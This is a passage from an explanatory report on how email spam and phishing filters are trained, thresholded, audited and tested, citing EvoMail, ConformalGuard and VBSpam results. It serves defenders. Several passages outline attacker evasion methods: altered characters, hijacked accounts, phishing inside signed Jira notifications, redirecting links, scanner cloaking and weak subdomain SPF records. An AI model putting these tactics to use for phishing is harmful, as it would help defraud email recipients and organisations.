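A filter can depend less on such guesses if it uses features that the spammer can't change without defeating the purpose of the message, such as where a phishing email sends its reader. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by extracting 40 types of entity from an email and computing five kinds of relation between them, on the grounds that the attack's purpose constrains some of these relations however the attacker rewrites the text. This approach still assumes that some changes are harder for the attacker than others, but that assumption may hold for longer than an estimate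 of how hard each word is to change.

### Training against simulated spammers

Recent systems replace the formula for the spammer's reply with a program that generates attacks. In *EvoMail* (2025), an attacking program alters existing emails and is rewarded for variants that get past the detector, differ from earlier attacks and stay fairly close to the original. The detector then trains on the emails it misclassified and keeps a compressed record of them. Over ten rounds, its F1 score rose from 0.78 to nearly 0.89.

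To test the detector against changing tactics, the researchers generated 60,000 emails in three phases. The first used familiar keywords and templates, the second added odd characters and rotating domains, and the third was machine-written phishing with forged headers and attachments. They trained the detector on the first phase and updated it on the others. Its AUC fell from 0.964 in the first phase to 0.917 in the third, while the AUC of BERT, an older language model, fell from 0.951 to 0.881.

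EvoMail's F1 score averaged 89.6% across the study's collections, but was 82.9% on third-phase attacks with patterns absent from training. BERT averaged 86.9% across the collections and scored 76.8% on those attacks. The two sets of scores come from different mail, so the differences between them are only a rough measure, but they suggest that training against simulated attacks reduced the damage from new patterns without eliminating it.

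The researchers designed the three phases themselves, so the new patterns were of kinds they had already thought of. The attacking program has a similar limit. It measures novelty as distance in the system's own feature space, so little drives it to explore differences that the features barely record. If a spammer moved an offer into an image, the listed features would mainly show a shorter text and one more attachment.

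Other recent work has the same restriction. *Every Character Counts* (2025) trains and tests phishing detectors on messages with altered characters, with a lower limit on the alterations in testing than in training. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a language model proposes phishing strategies, a simulated victim estimates how likely each message is to get a click, and the program keeps and recombines the most successful strategies. The first strategies come entirely from what the language model learned in training. Recombining them can produce attacks that nobody has written before, but these are unlikely to include a trick that depends on a newly discovered quirk of mail software.

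A stricter test would be to give the finished detector to a second team that had no part in designing the simulated attacks, and let that team choose what kind of change to make.

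## Deciding what the filter may do on its own

Some of a filter's scores will be wrong however the provider trains it, and the harm they do depends on what the filter may do before a person looks at the message. The filter can deliver a message, deliver it with a warning, move it to the junk folder or reject it. It can also hold the message in *quarantine*, a store outside the mailbox, or pass it to a slower check, such as a language model or a person.

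These actions differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. Recipients can find a legitimate message in their junk folder if they look, but sometimes only an administrator can release a quarantined one. When the filter rejects a message, the sending server gets an error, so an honest sender can find out that delivery failed and phone instead.

Microsoft's email service gives each message a *spam confidence level*. The default policy sends both ordinary and high-confidence spam to the junk folder, according to Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*. The "Standard" settings quarantine high-confidence spam, and the "Strict" settings quarantine both kinds. The filter never assigns levels 2, 3 or 4, which lie between legitimate mail and spam, so the scale has no equivalent of SpamBayes' "unsure".

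### Limits based on the costs of errors

The threshold derived earlier, k / (k + 1) for a false positive k times as bad as a missed spam message, assumes that the filter can only block or deliver. Adding the option of a check splits that single threshold into two. Suppose a check costs c, measured against a missed spam message, and always gives the right answer. For a message with probability p of being spam, the expected losses are then

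deliver: p

block: k(1 − p)

check: c

and checking is cheapest when

c < p < 1 − c / k

With k = 9 and c = 0.1, the filter should deliver messages with a spam probability below 10%, block those above 98.9% and send the rest for checking.

The harm done by a mistake also depends on the kind of message. If a delivered phishing email does 100 times as much harm as a delivered advertisement, and a false positive does the same harm as before, k falls to 0.09. Blocking is then better than delivering whenever the probability that the message is phishing is above about 8%. This is a good reason to keep separate categories. Microsoft's *Examine outbound spam filtering* lists five: spam, high-confidence spam, bulk email, phishing and high-confidence phishing. Organisations can choose the action for each.

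These limits work only while the probabilities are calibrated. In the earlier example, a disguise raised the share of spam among messages rated 95% legitimate from 5% to 21%. A 21% chance of spam would justify a check, but the filter still puts it at 5%, so the rule delivers the messages unchecked.

A provider that doesn't trust the probabilities can set the threshold by counting. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and sets its threshold so that 1% of them, or 100, go to quarantine. It then moves its payroll to an online service, and a tenth of its old mail gives way to notices asking staff to log in and confirm their details. If 30% of these 1,000 notices score above the threshold, the filter quarantines 300 of them and 90 of the other 9,000 messages. The false positive rate is now 3.9%, although nobody has changed the filter and spammers have done nothing. (The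 rise that Hakim and colleagues measured on newer legitimate mail was much larger.)

### A threshold with a guarantee

ConformalGuard, by Bista and colleagues, sets the threshold by a method called *conformal prediction*, which provides a guarantee about false positives. It needs a filter that no longer changes and a store of n legitimate messages that played no part in training it. For a new message x with score s(x), it computes

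p(x) = (1 + number of stored messages that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

This p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate message, not the probability that the message is phishing. With 2,000 stored messages, p(x) is at most 0.01 only if no more than 19 of them score as high as the new one.

A legitimate message has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less, and in general at most a probability α of getting a p-value of α or less. This guarantee requires the new message and the stored ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 2,001, so its chance of being in the top 20 is 20 / 2,001, just under 1%. Tied scores can only lower that chance. The guarantee holds however the filter computes its scores.

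The guarantee fails when new mail differs from the stored mail, because a payroll notice, for example, is not equally likely to take any rank among messages that include no such notices. Bista and colleagues give a weaker limit that still holds, α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between old and new legitimate mail. In the payroll example ε is 0.1, because a tenth of the new mail is of a kind the old mail lacked. This raises the limit from 1% to 11%. The 3.9% in the example is within that limit, but the limit is too loose to be much use.

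ConformalGuard uses the p-value to choose among four actions:

| p-value | Action | Legitimate messages, per 10,000, that get this action or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Deliver without review | All |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | Review by an analyst | At most 1,000 on average |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | Review by a specialist | At most 100 on average |
| 0.005 or less | Block automatically, reversibly | At most 50 on average |

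The guarantee strictly limits blocking but still allows a lot of review. In the researchers' tests with the limit at 0.10, BERT, which they had trained for the task, flagged 9.7% of legitimate mail, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 6.0%. Analysts at an organisation that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have to read several hundred of them, as well as the phishing.

At the 1% limit, the method made little difference to BERT, which produces finely graded scores. BERT still caught 99.5% of phishing and spam, and if 2% of the mail were phishing, its false positives would fall from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. GPT-4o's detection rate fell much more because the model used only ten different scores. With an ordinary threshold, GPT-4o caught 88.7% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate mail. The conformal threshold had to move to the next available score, where GPT-4o flagged only 0.1% of legitimate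 mail but caught just 56.4% of phishing and spam. Averaging three varied answers per email gave 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate mail flagged.

Bista and colleagues also took the stored messages from one archive and the test messages from another. With stored mail from Enron, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate SpamAssassin mail, or about 17 of 801 messages, compared with 9 when both sets came from SpamAssassin. In the reverse test, GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron mail. Claude flagged less than 1% in both tests. The breaches were small, but BERT had trained on mail from both archives, so only its threshold was tested on a new source.

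Each retraining changes the scores, so the provider needs fresh legitimate messages every time. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000. The provider also has to keep phishing out of this store of messages. If 20 high-scoring phishing emails got into a store of 2,000, a new message would have to outscore at least one of them to reach a p-value of 0.01, and the filter would flag almost nothing.

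The guarantee doesn't cover missed spam. A filter that delivered every message would satisfy it, and disguised spam that gets past the filter doesn't violate it.

### Checking mail the filter is sure about

Sending doubtful messages to a person is a form of *abstention*. A filter that did this only for messages it rated between 10% and 98.9% likely to be spam would still deliver both disguised messages from the earlier table, which it rated at 4.7% and 0.2%.

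*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a real phishing email from the June test by Virus Bulletin, a security-testing organisation. The email was a short, businesslike request to process a purchase order, with the harmful link inside an attached document. It probably came from a hijacked Microsoft 365 account. It passed every sender check, and Microsoft's filter gave it a spam confidence level of 1.

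Lowering the limit for checks far enough to include such messages would send a large share of ordinary mail to reviewers. Reviewers can instead check a random sample of delivered mail, including messages the filter was sure about. If a campaign makes up a share q of delivered mail, a sample of about 3 / q messages has a 95% chance of containing at least one message from it. For a share of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 messages.

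A provider can sample doubtful mail more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a filter delivers 100,000 messages in a week and rates 95,000 of them less than 5% likely to be spam. Reviewers check 500 of those and find 2 spam messages, then check 500 of the 5,000 more doubtful messages and find 50. Each checked message represents 190 in the first group and 10 in the second, so the estimates are 380 and 500 missed spam messages. Checking only the doubtful mail would have overlooked 43% of the estimated total. The 380 is very rough because it is based on only two examples, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 1,400.

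*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chart that can be updated as such checks come in. The chart keeps a running total that rises when outcomes fit a specified kind of miscalibration better than they fit the classifier's own probabilities. Suppose the filter gives each sampled message a 1% chance of being spam, and the provider wants to know if the true rate has reached 5%. Each spam message adds ln(0.05 / 0.01), or 1.61, to the total, and each legitimate one subtracts 0.04, but the total never falls below zero. The total tends to climb once more than about 2.5% of the sample is spam, and it triggers an alarm when it crosses a limit.

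Franck and colleagues tested the chart on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs, not on email. The chart requires no access to the classifier's internals, but it requires correct labels for a fair sample. User reports are a poor substitute because they are late and one-sided. Trap addresses are useful because almost any message the filter would have delivered to one is spam it missed, but they attract bulk campaigns more than targeted fraud.

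A provider that learns about a campaign an hour after delivery can also remove the messages from people's inboxes. Microsoft (2026) describes its own post-delivery removal as an increasingly critical backstop, even for customers who also use another company's filter.

### Signals that rewording leaves alone

A filter needs such backstops less if its score also depends on things the spammer can't change by editing the text. The most formal of these is *sender authentication*. The owner of a domain can use SPF to list the servers allowed to send its mail, and DKIM to sign messages digitally. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the visible "From" address, and lets the owner state what receivers should do with messages that fail.

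Authentication establishes which domain is responsible for a message, not whether its owner is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and configure its authentication correctly. Filters therefore also use the sender's *reputation*, which is based on the mail that a server or domain has sent before.

Links are useful to a filter because many attacks depend on them. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that 78% of email threats in the first quarter of 2026 were link-based. A filter can compare a link with known malicious addresses or open it in an isolated browser.

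Large providers can also detect sending patterns that no single customer would notice. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated payment-fraud campaign in the second quarter that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. On average, fewer than two people per organisation received it, so most administrators had few or no other messages to compare.

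Microsoft's documents describe how its email service combines these signals. The service first checks the sending server against lists of blocked and trusted addresses, then filters the content. A link to known spam or malicious content is enough for it to mark a message as spam, according to Microsoft's *Anti-spam protection FAQ*. Microsoft also lists an analyst's judgement, a DMARC failure and an administrator's own rules as possible reasons for a spam confidence level of 7. For bulk mail, which some recipients want and others don't, administrators choose a threshold after using Microsoft's reports to see which senders it would affect.

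Attackers mostly get around these signals by exploiting someone else's good reputation, sending from hijacked accounts or through well-known online services. One phishing email in the June test arrived as a validly signed notification from the project-management service Jira, because the attacker had put the fake warning inside a support ticket. Links can pass through a trusted site before leading elsewhere, or open a page that shows harmless content to anything that looks like a scanner.

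Badly configured authentication checks also help spammers. DMARC can accept a test passed by a subdomain as proof for the main domain. *Weak Subdomain SPF Lets 79,000 Domains Be Spoofed Past DMARC* (Touil, 2026) reports a study in which one weak subdomain record was enough to impersonate the main domain for 79,000 domains. Customers also override the results of these checks. Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft* that customers' exceptions applied to 63% of the emails that impersonated business services in September 2026, even though those emails had failed authentication. Microsoft limits the damage by still filtering high-confidence phishing when an administrator's rule bypasses most other spam filtering.

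### How well current filters do

Virus Bulletin tests commercial filters four times a year on live mail. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), published in September, covers eleven of them. Bitdefender's filter caught 99.994% of spam and blocked no legitimate mail. It was one of six to earn the higher award, which requires a filter to catch at least 99.5% of spam without a false positive on ordinary legitimate mail. Three more earned the standard award. The open-source filter Rspamd and its paid version earned neither.

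The June results give an idea of the spread. The test used 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones, along with 53 newsletters.

| Filter, June 2026 | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Eight commercial filters | 99.898% to 99.988% | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 2 |
| Rspamd | 68.013% | 39 |

Results can also change quickly. Rspamd had caught 91.0% a year before, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025). Coro's filter caught 92.8% in March 2026 and 99.9% in June, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026). Readers can't tell from these figures whether the spam, the software or its settings had changed.

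Răileanu and Luca singled out three messages from the September test that were hard to block: a Dutch warning about 631 viruses, a German demand for an unpaid invoice and a Romanian notice about renewing consent for online banking. None had an attachment. The invoice and the bank notice both came from domains with valid signatures. The invoice's link led to a page that examined the visitor's browser before redirecting it. The bank notice obfuscated its link, rather than its words, by writing a numeric internet address in an unusual format. Răileanu and Luca didn't publish how many filters missed each message.

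Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology* describes a test that sends spam from trap networks to every filter at once, with as little delay as possible. Legitimate mail comes mostly from discussion lists and is mainly in English. Virus Bulletin rewrites the recipient's address throughout each message, which can break DKIM signatures, so filters may not get full credit for using them.

The final score is the percentage of spam caught minus five times the false positive percentage. Because the test included far less legitimate mail than spam, blocking one legitimate message in June lowered a filter's score as much as missing about 410 spam messages. The small sample of legitimate mail also limits what we can conclude from a perfect result. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.25% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 1,177 messages in the sample right.

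Results are likely to be somewhat worse in ordinary use, for several reasons. About half the tested vendors keep their results private. Outside the official test periods, participants receive weekly feedback that includes copies of messages their filters misclassified, so they can tune their filters to the same sources. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam for end-users* adds that vendors fund most of the testing and that the mail includes no targeted phishing or emails impersonating a chief executive.

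A separate test in August shows the value of a second check. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), Microsoft 365 let through 131 of 93,734 spam messages, 4 of 9,725 phishing emails and 21 of 1,013 emails with malware. Two add-on filters then caught 96% and 94% of the spam it had missed. Virus Bulletin warns against judging Microsoft's service by these figures, which come from a single configuration.

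### Why spam is a favourable case

Filters can have catch rates above 99.9% even though a small change defeated a filter in the experiments, partly because spam campaigns are so large. Suppose a filter misses the first 1,000 copies of a million-message campaign, learns from them and blocks the rest. It has caught 99.9% of the campaign, even though it missed every copy until it learned the new form.

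This works only if the filter gets labels quickly. Bulk spam provides them because copies reach trap addresses and users who report them. The provider also has to update the filter while the campaign is still running. In SEPPmail's *VBSpam report* (2023), one of the company's managing directors says its team adjusts more than 1,000 rules every day. Signals such as the sender and the link can catch some copies before the text classifier has learned anything.

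The first 1,000 misses must also do little harm. If they are advertisements, a thousand people each spend a few seconds deleting a message, and the provider gets its labels.

Targeted payment fraud lacks most of these advantages. A criminal who impersonates a supplier or a manager may need only one employee to send one payment, and the filter may not get the correct label until the money is gone. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). That averages about $123,000 per complaint, though many attempts fail and never lead to a complaint.

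The same article describes a related campaign that the security company Proofpoint found. Someone wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company, each time from a different real mailbox, about a different property and in different words. The first messages asked ordinary questions, such as whether a viewing was possible that week. Later ones invited the agents to a video meeting, and in one thread the meeting link went through a real Google address before leading to an unrelated site.

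The filter had no earlier mail from these senders to compare, and the first message contained no repeated text or suspicious link. The filter couldn't treat every unknown sender as suspicious, because estate agents depend on enquiries from people they don't know. Proofpoint suggests analysing what the sender wants the recipient to do. That may help once the request for a meeting arrives, but the opening question about a viewing is the same one a real buyer would ask. Proofpoint sells such a system, and the article gives no error rates for it.

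Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either. A fraudulent message that looks like a normal enquiry gets a normal enquiry's score, so a threshold low enough to block it would also block real enquiries from customers. A company can instead have staff confirm any new bank details through a phone number already on file before they send money. This can prevent the loss even when the filter was fully confident that the email was legitimate.
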